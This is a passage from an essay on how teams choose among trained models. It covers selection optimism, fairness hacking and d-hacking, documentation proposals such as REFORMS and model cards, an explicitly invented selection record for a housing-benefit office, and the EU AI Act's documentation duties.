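Asking the public doesn't remove the difficulty. In their main experiments, Srivastava and colleagues showed participants two equally accurate models' predictions for ten people, along with the true outcomes, and asked which model was more discriminatory. In the cancer scenario, 73% of participants gave answers that clearly fitted *demographic parity*, which requires equal shares of positive predictions in each group, whether or not they are right. For breast cancer, that would mean flagging equal shares of men and women, which makes little medical sense.

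The dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, was also about the measure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which designed the tool, replied that it was about equally accurate for both groups. In *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, Harrison, Hanson and Ur treat this as a question of model selection, in which Northpointe may have had to choose between a model with equal accuracy for both groups and one with equal false-positive rates. They had to invent the second model for their illustration because Northpointe's report did not describe any alternatives.

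The recorded outcome may also be a poor stand-in for what an institution cares about. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) gives the example of whether a child is "at risk", which developers have to replace with something they can measure. A model can then predict the substitute more accurately without being any better at identifying children in danger. The lender has a mild version of this problem, because it counts a loan ninety days late as a default, although a borrower who eventually pays in full may cost it little.

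### The luck of the winner

When a team scores many candidate models on a chosen measure and picks the best, the winner's score usually overstates its true performance, because the team picked it partly for its luck on the cases used for scoring. *Selection optimism* is the size of this overstatement.

Take fifty models that would each be right about exactly 90% of all future cases. A team tests each one on its own random sample of 2,000 cases, so their errors are independent. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true figure, is

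√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067

or 0.67 percentage points. Any one model has about a 7% chance of scoring 91% or more. The chance that none of the fifty does so is 0.93 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 3%. It is therefore almost certain that at least one model will look a full point better than it is.

On average, the highest of fifty independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

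90 + 2.25 × 0.67 ≈ 91.5%

The selection optimism is 1.5 points, even though no model is better than any other. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around a winning score of 91.5% would run from about 90.3% to 92.7% and miss the true figure of 90%. The expected best score would be about 91.0% with ten models and about 91.8% with two hundred. Testing each model on more cases reduces the optimism more than trying fewer models. With 10,000 cases per model, the best of fifty would score about 90.7% on average.

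In practice, candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the models' true accuracies also varied around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.67 points, the winner would score about 92.1% on average and have a true accuracy of about 91.1%. Choosing the top scorer would still be sensible. Selection optimism is mainly a reason to distrust the winner's score, and it undermines the choice itself only when candidates differ little in quality compared with the noise.

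Teams normally test all their candidates on the same cases, as the lender did, and this changes the calculation. If the sample happens to contain many easy cases, every model scores too high, but that shared luck doesn't help any one of them to win. Only luck that differs between models produces selection optimism. If the scores of any two models have correlation ρ, the expected optimism for the fifty models becomes

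2.25 × 0.67 × √(1 − ρ)

When there are only two possible predictions, ρ depends on how often the models disagree. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors disagree on 18% of cases. If they disagree on only 4.5%, the correlation is 0.75 and the optimism falls by half, so the expected best score is about 90.8%. If all fifty models make identical predictions, there is no selection optimism, but the score is still uncertain by 0.67 points because of the luck they share. Predictive multiplicity therefore also makes winning scores less reliable, since luck can raise the best score more when the models disagree more.

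A fresh test set removes the bias. If the team tests the winner on 2,000 new cases that had no influence on the choice, its expected score is 90%, because its luck on the earlier cases does not carry over. The new score has the same standard error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The lender's team set aside 10,000 loans for this purpose, but can use them this way only once. If the team dislikes the result, tries more models and tests again on the same loans, the loans become part of the selection. Companies that privately test several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publish only the best result benefit from selection optimism in the same way.

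The lender's top thirteen models had AUCs within 0.002 of one another. If a tenth of the validation loans defaulted, the standard error for an AUC of 0.78 is about 0.009, using a standard approximation. The differences between models are estimated more precisely than the individual scores, because every model was tested on the same loans. Even so, a lead of 0.001 for one seed over another is very weak evidence that the leading model will do better on next year's applicants.

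### How many tries, and over what range

The lender's team trained 100 boosted models but only 20 logistic regressions, so boosting had five times as many chances to find good settings or to score well by luck. If the team concludes that boosting is the better algorithm for its loans, part of the advantage it found may be due to the extra tries.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score for each possible number of trials. If V is the score of one randomly chosen combination of settings, the expected best of n trials is

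Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the possible scores v. The expression in brackets is the chance that the best of the n trials scores exactly v. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from trials they have already run, so the method needs no extra training. For example, suppose four random trials score 70, 74, 76 and 80. The expected best of one trial is their average, 75. For two trials the formula gives 77.0, and for larger numbers it approaches 80.

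Dodge and colleagues ran fifty trials each of logistic regression and a neural network on a task that sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more, so the winner depended on when the researcher stopped. Dodge and colleagues also estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, would take about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. The BiDAF paper did not say how its developers had tuned the model.

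Their estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, provided the scores vary, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so its estimate for the best of two includes pairs in which the same trial appears twice. Averaging over the six pairs of different trials in the example gives 77.7 instead of 77.0. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, this bias put the wrong neural network ahead. They also tested confidence intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the observed scores. For the best of twenty trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

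Even after the bias is corrected, the curve reflects luck as well as model quality. If fifty equally good models were tested independently, the curve would rise by chance alone from 90% for one trial to about 91.5% for fifty. The curve is useful for comparing methods given the same number of trials, but measuring how well the winner performs still requires a fresh test set.

The range of settings searched can matter as much as the number of trials. In the search that made the training algorithm Adam look worse than its rivals, Cooper and colleagues followed a well-known experiment and tuned only the learning rate (the size of each training step). Their second search also tuned a setting called epsilon. A significance test would not have exposed the problem with the first search, because it accounts for how the results might vary if someone repeated the same search, but not for how they might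 change if someone searched a different range of settings.

To guard against this, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can choose any search settings and seeds, within a limit on computing time, to mislead a researcher. Their defence is to run many random trials, divide them into groups, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof that this works assumes a limit on how much the possible search ranges can differ, so someone still has to choose reasonable ranges. Cooper and colleagues chose theirs by shifting the range for epsilon until Adam's performance began to fall.

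They then tried a less strict version of the defence, with 200 trials for each training algorithm. They drew small subsets of the results 10,000 times and recorded which conclusion the majority in each subset supported. In 78.8% of the draws, the conclusion was that stochastic gradient descent, one of the simpler rivals, did not outperform Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who required 80% would draw no conclusion. A team choosing a model would often have to admit that it could not tell the candidates apart, and it would then need some other reason for its choice.

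Cooper repeats in the 2024 dissertation that researchers should state how they chose their search settings, and argues that avoiding this kind of deception matters as much as reproducibility. Reproducibility alone does not prevent the deception, because anyone with the code and seeds could rerun the first search exactly and get the same misleading ranking.

### Picking the analysis that looks fair

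A team that wants to show its model is fair has even more freedom, because it can choose the groups and the test population as well as the measure. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how a developer could report only the measures on which a model looks fair, or add and remove protected attributes until it does. They use the COMPAS dispute to illustrate the problem of competing measures, but do not accuse either side of deliberate fairness hacking.

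In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) investigated how much room there is for such choices. They used *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology in which researchers run every plausible combination of their analysis decisions and report all the results. Their models predicted which low-income Americans under 65 had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, including the algorithm, the treatment of age and income, and the cutoff, which gave 61,440 combinations.

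Each resulting model's unfairness score was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in the true positive rate and the other in the false positive rate, here the share of people without coverage whom the model predicted to have it. A score of 0 meant equal rates and 1 the greatest possible difference. The scores covered the whole range and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19). The decision that affected unfairness most was whether to preserve the proportions of outcomes or racial groups when splitting the data into training and test sets, a choice few developers would think needs a rationale. It explained 37.5% of the variation in unfairness on its own, and its interaction with the cutoff explained another 31.3%.

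Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and changed how they evaluated it. They could compare white people with everyone else or compare all racial groups separately, include or leave out certain groups, and use the full test data or a subset such as San Francisco residents. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.51% of the models, the unfairness score varied by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

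These figures probably exaggerate how much freedom a careful evaluator has. The measure uses the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. In a group with a handful of people, one or two predictions can move an error rate from 0 to 1, so a developer can change the score greatly by merging that group with others or leaving it out. But an evaluator still has to decide how to handle very small groups, and a reader who sees only the final score will not know what the evaluator decided.

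A multiverse analysis could help a dishonest developer find the most flattering evaluation. Simson and colleagues therefore warn against picking the best result and recommend publishing all the results with the model. Re-evaluating one model in 28 ways takes little compute because it requires no retraining. A random 1% of the combinations of design decisions was enough to identify the most important decisions.

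A developer who keeps the measure and the groups fixed can still get a flattering result by chance. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the title term, short for "discrimination-hacking", to mean selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when it may not be fair in use. A developer can do this deliberately or by accident. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of classifier on ten random divisions of each of two datasets, one of Boston mortgages and one of German credit. They used software that tries to equalise the shares of men and women who receive a positive prediction. The table gives the gap between men and women in percentage points, first as an average over ten test sets and then for the one test set on which logistic regression looked best.

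| Type of model | Mortgages: average | Mortgages: one test set | German credit: average | German credit: one test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model type on average in both datasets, by a wide margin for mortgages. A developer who reported only the selected test set could still present it as the fairest.

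The samples were small. The German data cover 1,000 people, so each test set had 200. If a third of them were women and the model approved 70% of each sex, the measured gap would have a standard error of about seven percentage points from chance alone. The German averages are therefore too close together to establish which type is fairest, and much of the movement between test sets may be noise. The warning about d-hacking still holds, because a small test set is where a developer could find a flattering result. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often d-hacking would succeed with the much larger datasets that big lenders hold.

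A fresh test set from the same source would expose this kind of luck, but not a change in the population. Black, Gillis and Hall also trained models on mortgages from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. The random forest was the fairest model in Suffolk County, with a gap of 1.02 points, but in the new area its gap was 5.94 points and the support vector machine had a smaller one, 2.68.

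A critic who searches through thousands of alternatives to a lender's model after the fact can be as subject to selection optimism as the lender was. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) finds that, on a fixed population, someone looking back can almost always identify a model that would have served the same business needs with smaller disparities. It is harder to show that this model would also do better for people not yet in the data.

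Black, Gillis and Hall want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They point out that American discrimination law has long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not just random variation, and they argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. This seems reasonable, because the company knows how many models and tests it tried, while an outsider usually sees only the result the company chose to present.

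### What a reader needs to know

To judge a claim that one model beat the others, a reader needs to know how many candidates the team tried with each method and over what ranges of settings. The reader also needs to know which measures and groups the team examined, including any it did not report, and whether the final test cases influenced any earlier choice. The reader needs some indication of the score's uncertainty as well, preferably for the difference between the winner and its closest rivals.

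Researchers have often left out much of this. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing:

| Information | Share of papers that reported it |
| --- | --- |
| How the authors divided the data | 92% |
| Best settings found | 74% |
| Validation score | 24% |
| How they searched for settings | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
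| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Ranges of settings searched | 8% |

Most papers described the winner's settings, but few gave the number of trials or the ranges searched, so readers could seldom tell how extensive the search had been. The survey did not count how often authors reused their test data or left out measures they had examined. It also covers only one conference in one field, and reporting may have improved since. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist from 2019. Companies that deploy models have no equivalent duty to publish their experiments, so these percentages are weak evidence about lenders or hospitals.

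## What a record of the choice should contain

A log of the lender's 220 runs would leave out the team's reasons, so the team would also need a *selection record*, a document that lists the candidates, the criteria, the results, the choice, the reasons for it and who decided. Researchers and regulators have proposed several kinds of documentation that cover parts of this for different purposes, but each omits something that a person questioning the choice would want to know.

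### Four proposals

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use a model's performance as evidence. Researchers must describe all the models they trained, justify the types of model they used, and explain how they tuned the hyperparameters and selected the models they report. They must also justify the measure they used for the selection and give the uncertainty of their scores. If they compare their model with others, they must show that the comparison is fair, since a less-tuned model is easy to beat. The item on selection guards mainly against selection optimism. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study on predicting civil wars that failed to reproduce because of improper model selection.

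The checklist covers how researchers selected a model more than why. Kapoor and colleagues mention predictive multiplicity in their guidance, but "we took the model with the highest validation AUC" would still fully answer the item on model selection. The description of "all models trained" covers inputs, outputs, type and training method, so the lender's team could probably satisfy it by describing three algorithms rather than 220 models.

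Kapoor and colleagues also exclude predictive analytics, their term for projects like the lender's. They argue that companies often only need to know which of several models to deploy, and can easily check later whether the predictions came true. This argument works for their example, predicting clicks on advertisements, but is weaker for loans, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

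Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, draw on the way English courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts mostly examine how officials reached a decision, for example whether they considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and seldom whether the outcome was right. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to make automated decisions reviewable in the same way, by keeping records at twelve steps from procurement to disclosure. At the training step, developers would record the approaches they tried, including any they discarded, along with tuning details and test results, and managers would document their approval. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a lender had tried logistic regression and how well the model performed, though the framework doesn't specifically require the lender to record why it discarded that model.

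Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything. A reviewer with too much material may miss what matters, and detailed records about people create privacy risks. They want records to be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the likely forum and easy for it to understand. The lender could follow this advice by discussing its top thirteen models in the record and leaving the other 207 in the log.

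Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, divide the design of a machine-learning system into eight choices, and ask developers to write down a reason for each. The lender might begin like this:

| Choice | What the developer has to settle | The lender's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | What the model is for | Predict default, to help decide on loan applications |
| Training data | Which examples show the desired behaviour | 40,000 past loans |
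| Data representation | Which features of the examples matter | Income, debts and payment history |
| Model type | What patterns to expect, and how complex | Boosted trees, because the effect of debt may depend on income |
| Optimisation objective | How training ranks possible versions of the model | Penalise confident wrong predictions most |
| Learning algorithm | How the computer searches for the best version | Add trees one at a time |
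| Output | What form the result takes | A probability, with refusal above 20% |
| Evaluation | How to measure performance in actual use | AUC on loans kept out of training |

These answers describe the program that produces models, and developers can write them before it has produced any. Enni and Assent compare writing them early to registering an experiment in advance, because it commits developers to expectations that others can check. For example, many researchers assumed that image-recognition networks recognize objects by their shapes, but experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture. If a developer had cited shape recognition as a reason for using such a network, a reviewer could now see that the reason was wrong.

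However, the eight answers don't explain the final selection, because five boosted models that differ only in their random seed would have the same answers. The question about the optimisation objective concerns competing models, but only the versions that the computer compares during training.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) addresses alternatives more directly. It is a catalogue for developers and outside assessors, written at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. Its item on interpretability requires developers to document which models they considered, show that they evaluated how interpretable these were, and explain their choice. Developers who use no interpretable model, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, must explain why not. The lender would therefore have to state what it gained by using boosted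 trees, but would not have to explain why it passed over a fairer boosted model or one trained with a different random seed.

A separate part of the catalogue, on auditability, includes measures for storing training and test data, software versions and the model's parameters, so that an assessor can trace or reproduce the model's outputs. These measures concern the system in use, so a developer could follow them and still delete every rejected model.

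The four proposals differ most in how they treat the models that lost:

| What the record includes | REFORMS checklist | Reviewability | Eight design choices | Fraunhofer item on interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the type of model | Yes | Type only | Yes | Yes |
| Alternatives | Described by type | Approaches tried and discarded | No | Models considered |
| How or why the winner won | How | Test results | No | Why |
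| Reason against each loser | No | No | No | Only for interpretable models as a class |
| Who approved the choice | No | Yes | No | No |
| When to reconsider | No | Plans for reassessment | Limits that may change, such as computing budget | No |

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives advice that comes closer to describing a selection record. It recommends that organisations document how they chose a model, so that they can show they considered the effect on the people it will make decisions about. They should also record their deliberations if they choose a "black box", which the ICO says includes random forests and other ensembles. The advice extends to *challenger models*, opaque models that some banks and insurers train for comparison while using a simpler one for customers. An organisation that followed this advice would have a record of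 at least one model it did not deploy.

### What a model card leaves out

The best-known document about a trained model is probably the *model card*, a short standard description that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Cobbe and colleagues list its nine headings, which include intended use, training data, performance measures, results and ethical considerations. Enni and Assent say that model cards document facts about finished models.

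A card for the lender's winning model might include its AUC of 0.781, a comparison of its error rates for men and women, and a warning against using it for business loans. All of this could be correct and useful, but if the card described only the winner, it would look the same whether the team had trained one model or 220. A reader could not estimate the selection optimism in the score or know that a dozen other models came within 0.002 of it. The reader also could not tell whether any of those twelve had a smaller gap in error rates between men and women.

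A team can fix this by attaching more information. Enni and Assent suggest adding their design answers to a model card, which could also hold a selection record.

### Design reasons in older engineering practice

Designers in other fields were recording rejected options long before this. In 1991 Allan MacLean and colleagues, who studied how people design computer interfaces, published a notation called *Questions, Options and Criteria* (QOC). A question is an issue the design must settle, the options are possible answers, and the criteria are reasons to prefer one answer to another. The designer diagrams these, with a solid line from an option to each criterion it meets well and a dashed line to each it meets badly. For the lender, the question might be which type of model to use. Boosted trees could have a solid line to accuracy and a dashed line to ease of explanation, and logistic regression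 could have the reverse.

The rejected options stay in the diagram with the criteria that counted against them. Someone who later disagrees with the design can propose another option, add a criterion or dispute one of the lines. For trained models, though, solid and dashed lines are too coarse, because the record has to include each score and its uncertainty.

Many software teams use a simpler format, the *architecture decision record*, which the programmer Michael Nygard described in 2011. It is a page or two about one decision, with headings for the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and keeps the old one, marked as superseded. This would suit model selection because developers retrain models often, and a person refused a loan last year needs to know why the lender chose last year's model.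 Nygard's format has no separate heading for rejected options, but some later templates have one.

### A worked example

The invented record below combines QOC's options and criteria with the dated status of an architecture decision record, and adds test results. In this example, a city office handles 40,000 housing-benefit claims a year and can investigate 4,000 that a model picks out. Its investigators also check 2,000 claims a year at random, which lets the office estimate how much fraud a model would miss.

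**Selection record 7: model for choosing housing-benefit claims to investigate**

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Status | Accepted 14 September 2026. Replaces record 4. |
| Question | Which model should rank claims? Investigators will check the top 10%. |
| Shortlisted candidates | A: points score in use since 2021 (baseline model). B: logistic regression using 12 facts. C: random forest. D: gradient boosting. |
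| Search | 10 settings for B and 60 each for C and D, using training data only. Log 7 has all 130 runs. |
| Comparison data | The random checks of 2023 and 2024: 4,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent. |
| Criteria and weights, fixed 2 June 2026 before training | Share of fraud found, 50%. Gap between claimants born abroad and others in the share of honest claimants flagged, 30%. Clarity to caseworkers, 20%. |
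| Reasons for the criteria | Fraud costs the city money. Investigations delay payments to honest people, and this burden should not fall mainly on one group. Caseworkers have to tell claimants why the office is investigating them. |
| Scales from 0 to 100, fixed on the same day | Fraud found: 30% scores 0 and 70% scores 100. Gap: 10 points scores 0 and no gap scores 100. Clarity: the percentage itself. |
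| Limit, fixed on the same day | No model with a measured gap above 5 points. |

| Result, with 95% margin | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of fraud found | 42% ± 7 | 52% ± 7 | 55% ± 7 | 57% ± 7 |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.2 ± 2.1 | 1.7 ± 2.1 | 4.6 ± 2.2 | 7.4 ± 2.3 |
| Clarity: share of 40 flagged claims for which caseworkers could name the main reason | 95% ± 7 | 90% ± 9 | 55% ± 15 | 50% ± 15 |
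| Weighted total | 57 | 70 | 58 | 52 |

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Choice | B |
| Why not A | It found 20 fewer frauds than B (± 14). |
| Why not C | It found 6 more frauds than B (± 13), which may be chance. It had a larger gap and was harder to explain. |
| Why not D | Its gap is above the limit. |
| Final test of B | On the 2,000 random checks of 2025, B found 50 of 100 frauds (50% ± 10), with a gap of 2.4 points (± 3.0). |
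| Dissent | T. Brandt, head of investigations, prefers D. If its lead over B is real, choosing B will miss about 100 more frauds a year. |
| Decided by | R. Holm, director of benefits. |
| Reopen if | A yearly random check shows B finding less than 40% of fraud or a gap above 5 points, the legal definition of fraud changes, or someone finds an error that affects the comparison. Review by September 2028 in any case. |
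| Kept for ten years | All four models, their predictions, the data and log 7. |

B's total is 0.5 × 55 + 0.3 × 83 + 0.2 × 90, or about 70. The date on the weights matters because a team that has seen the results can look for weights that favour the model it already prefers. Here the result doesn't depend much on the weights. If the weights for gap and clarity stayed in the same proportion to each other, C would overtake B only if fraud found carried more than about 81% of the total weight.

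The scales can matter as much as the weights. If the office had scored fraud found from 0 at 50% to 100 at 60%, B would have totalled 52.9, D 52.8 and C 52.2, with the same weights and test results. A narrower scale makes each percentage point of fraud found worth more, so the record also gives a date for the scales.

A single total also doesn't show how uncertain the results are. C passed the limit with a gap of 4.6 points, but its true gap could plausibly be from 2.4 to 6.8. A stricter office might have required that whole range to be under 5, which would have excluded C but not B. D found ten more frauds than B in the sample. If D caught 34 that B missed and B caught 24 that D missed, the margin of error on that lead would be about 15, so Brandt's 100 extra frauds a year might or might not exist. A later reader can see from the dissent what the office risked giving up if they do.

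The record is weakest in explaining the numbers that people chose. It includes reasons for caring about fraud, unequal burdens and clarity, but none for weighting them 50, 30 and 20, or for setting the limit at 5 points rather than 8. A reviewer could reasonably ask Holm about that, and the record at least makes clear which numbers to question and whom to ask.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some documentation for high-risk systems. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so it would cover the lender's model if the model operated in the EU. It also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, but it is less clear whether this includes a model that only picks claims for investigation.

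Article 11 requires the provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, to prepare technical documentation, and Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, these include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The provider must also describe what the system optimises for and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's other requirements, explain why its performance measures are appropriate, and report accuracy for specific groups. The documentation must include test logs, as well as test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

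The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, leaves Annex IV unchanged but lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, provide the information on a simplified form. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, it also postpones the duty to provide this information from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

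A system already on the market or in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private lender that deployed its model in 2026 and kept the same design might therefore never have to prepare the file.

Article 18 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, so a system could still be in use when the duty ends. The file is also for notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. None of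 these provisions gives a refused applicant access to the file.

The file may not have to explain the choice among trained models either. Annex IV never mentions candidates, alternatives or rejected models. Its phrase about design choices appears in an item on the design specifications of "the system", and under Article 11 the file's purpose is to show that this system complies. On this reading, the lender could write that it used boosted trees because they handle complex relationships well, report an AUC of 0.781, and leave out the other 219 models. It would have explained its choice of design, roughly in the sense of Enni and Assent's eight choices, but not why it picked one trained model over another with the same design.

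The Act can arguably be read more broadly, because choosing a model can involve a trade-off relevant to its requirements. If the lender gave up 0.002 of AUC to get a model that discriminated less, or refused to do so, that decision may belong in the file. The test logs might also contain the rejected models' results, since Annex IV requires documentation of the validation procedures and the team compared the models during validation. But a log of scores doesn't explain why the team chose one model, and the trade-off clause covers only decisions about meeting the Act's requirements. A choice between two models trained with different seeds, which refuse different applicants but have the same accuracy and the same gaps between groups, would probably fall outside both requirements.

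The narrower reading fits the text better, at least for choices between models of the same design. The duty does not yet apply, so no authority has had to enforce either reading.

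## Why reasons are hard to record and to trust

The benefits office in the invented example could write its selection record because its staff noticed the choices they were making, had time to describe them and were willing to let others read the record. Real teams often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Even a team that writes down its reasons may have chosen the model for other reasons.

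### Choices that nobody notices

Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed nine academic researchers about data analyses they had published. They first read each paper and its code, then asked what else the researcher could have done at each step. One simple experiment on web design and reading involved nine decisions, and the alternatives allowed more than 5,000 ways of calculating the final results. The median across the nine projects was 1,632 ways. Most of the researchers had thought hard about which variables and models to use, but they had often not realised that preparing the data or testing for significance involved decisions too.

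When the researchers did give reasons, about a third (62 of 190) were based on earlier studies or standard practice. Another 23 concerned the limits of their own knowledge, such as "I don't know how to do this really." Few lenders would put a reason like that in a selection record, even though it is honest.

Liu and colleagues also found 52 cases where a researcher had tried an approach and left it out of the paper. In 15 of them, the researcher preferred the results of another approach. In 16, the researcher considered the omitted approach incorrect, though the interviewers could not always tell whether the researcher had decided this before or after seeing the results. Another 16 involved social pressures, such as co-authors who disliked a method or a journal's page limit. In the other five, the results were similar, so reporting one of them seemed enough. The lender's team would probably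 give this last reason for dropping the twelve runner-up models, although those models might have refused different applicants.

The nine researchers were volunteers, six of them doctoral students, and they were recalling decisions long after making them. We therefore can't use the counts to estimate how often a bank's developers behave this way, but a larger study had broadly similar findings. In 2018 Adam Rule, Aurélien Tabard and James Hollan examined more than a million computational notebooks, files in which analysts can combine code, results and commentary. A quarter contained no explanatory text. In a separate sample of about 200 academic notebooks, most described the methods but only a minority discussed the reasoning.

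Liu and colleagues suggest software that tracks every version of an analysis and maps the alternatives an analyst tried. With such software, nobody would have to list 220 models by hand. The software wouldn't supply the reasons for a choice, and Liu and colleagues warn that even with a complete history, people may misremember an explanation they thought of afterwards as one they had from the start. They therefore also suggest that teams map and debate their decisions before the analysis begins. The lender's team could use that debate to set the cutoff for its shortlist, such as 0.002 below the best AUC.

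### Who writes the record and who uses it

In 1988 the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin argued that software for groups often fails because some people have to do extra work while others get the benefit. One of his examples was the shared calendar, which everyone had to keep up to date but which mainly helped the managers who called meetings. Selection records have the same problem. A developer has to write the record at the end of a project, when the next project is due to start, but the person who needs it may be an auditor or a refused applicant two years later.

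Model cards show what developers document voluntarily. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. In October 2022, only about 43% of the models on the site had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation. Liang and colleagues identified sections by keyword, so these section rates are approximate.

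Only 2% of the cards covered environmental impact, and tools that train models automatically had generated about 85% of those sections. The share of cards with this section was rising, while the shares for most other sections were falling. Automation can therefore add facts that developers would otherwise leave out. A tool can estimate a model's carbon emissions, but someone has to supply the team's reasons for preferring one model to another.

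Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation benefits the developer. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. A developer who wants users therefore has some reason to write a card, but a lender won't attract borrowers by describing the models it rejected. The experiment was also possible only because an outsider can describe a finished model, but nobody outside the development team could have recorded why the team chose it.

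Effort does not seem to be the only obstacle to keeping good records, since AI agents can write quickly and still often fail to do it. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave each of nine agents fifteen recent scientific papers and asked for a follow-up study to each paper. The instructions required supporting files close to what a selection record needs, including a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each random seed and a record of what the agent had attempted. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

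The best answer to Grudin's problem is probably to give someone with power over the project a reason to want the record. If the lender's managers refused to deploy a model without a record, the team would have to write one to finish the job. Software could fill in the candidates and scores, so the developers would spend their 40 minutes on the reasons.

### Reasons written after the choice

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological research on what happens when people expect to justify their decisions. It concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how people reached the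 decision instead of only how it turned out.

An experiment with 325 participants shows why it matters when people record their thoughts. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked for people's views on four political issues, such as capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and half afterwards. Trained scorers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant that the person saw only one side of the issue and 3 meant that they recognised different considerations without connecting them.

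| Whom the participants expected to face | Thoughts written before the opinion | Thoughts written after the opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know raised people's average score by about half a point if they wrote before giving their opinion, and lowered it by a quarter of a point if they gave their opinion first. Both groups knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, so advance warning alone was not enough to raise the score. Once people had taken a position, they used their thoughts to defend it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that defending a position this way makes people "more extreme and more rigid".

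Participants who knew the other person's views had the easier option of agreeing. If they wrote their thoughts first, they gave more liberal opinions to a liberal and more conservative ones to a conservative. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar effect in a simulated work meeting, where staff from several advertising agencies evaluated advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept rather than the most accurate information. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis lists other features of an audience that could matter, such as whether it tolerates dissent.

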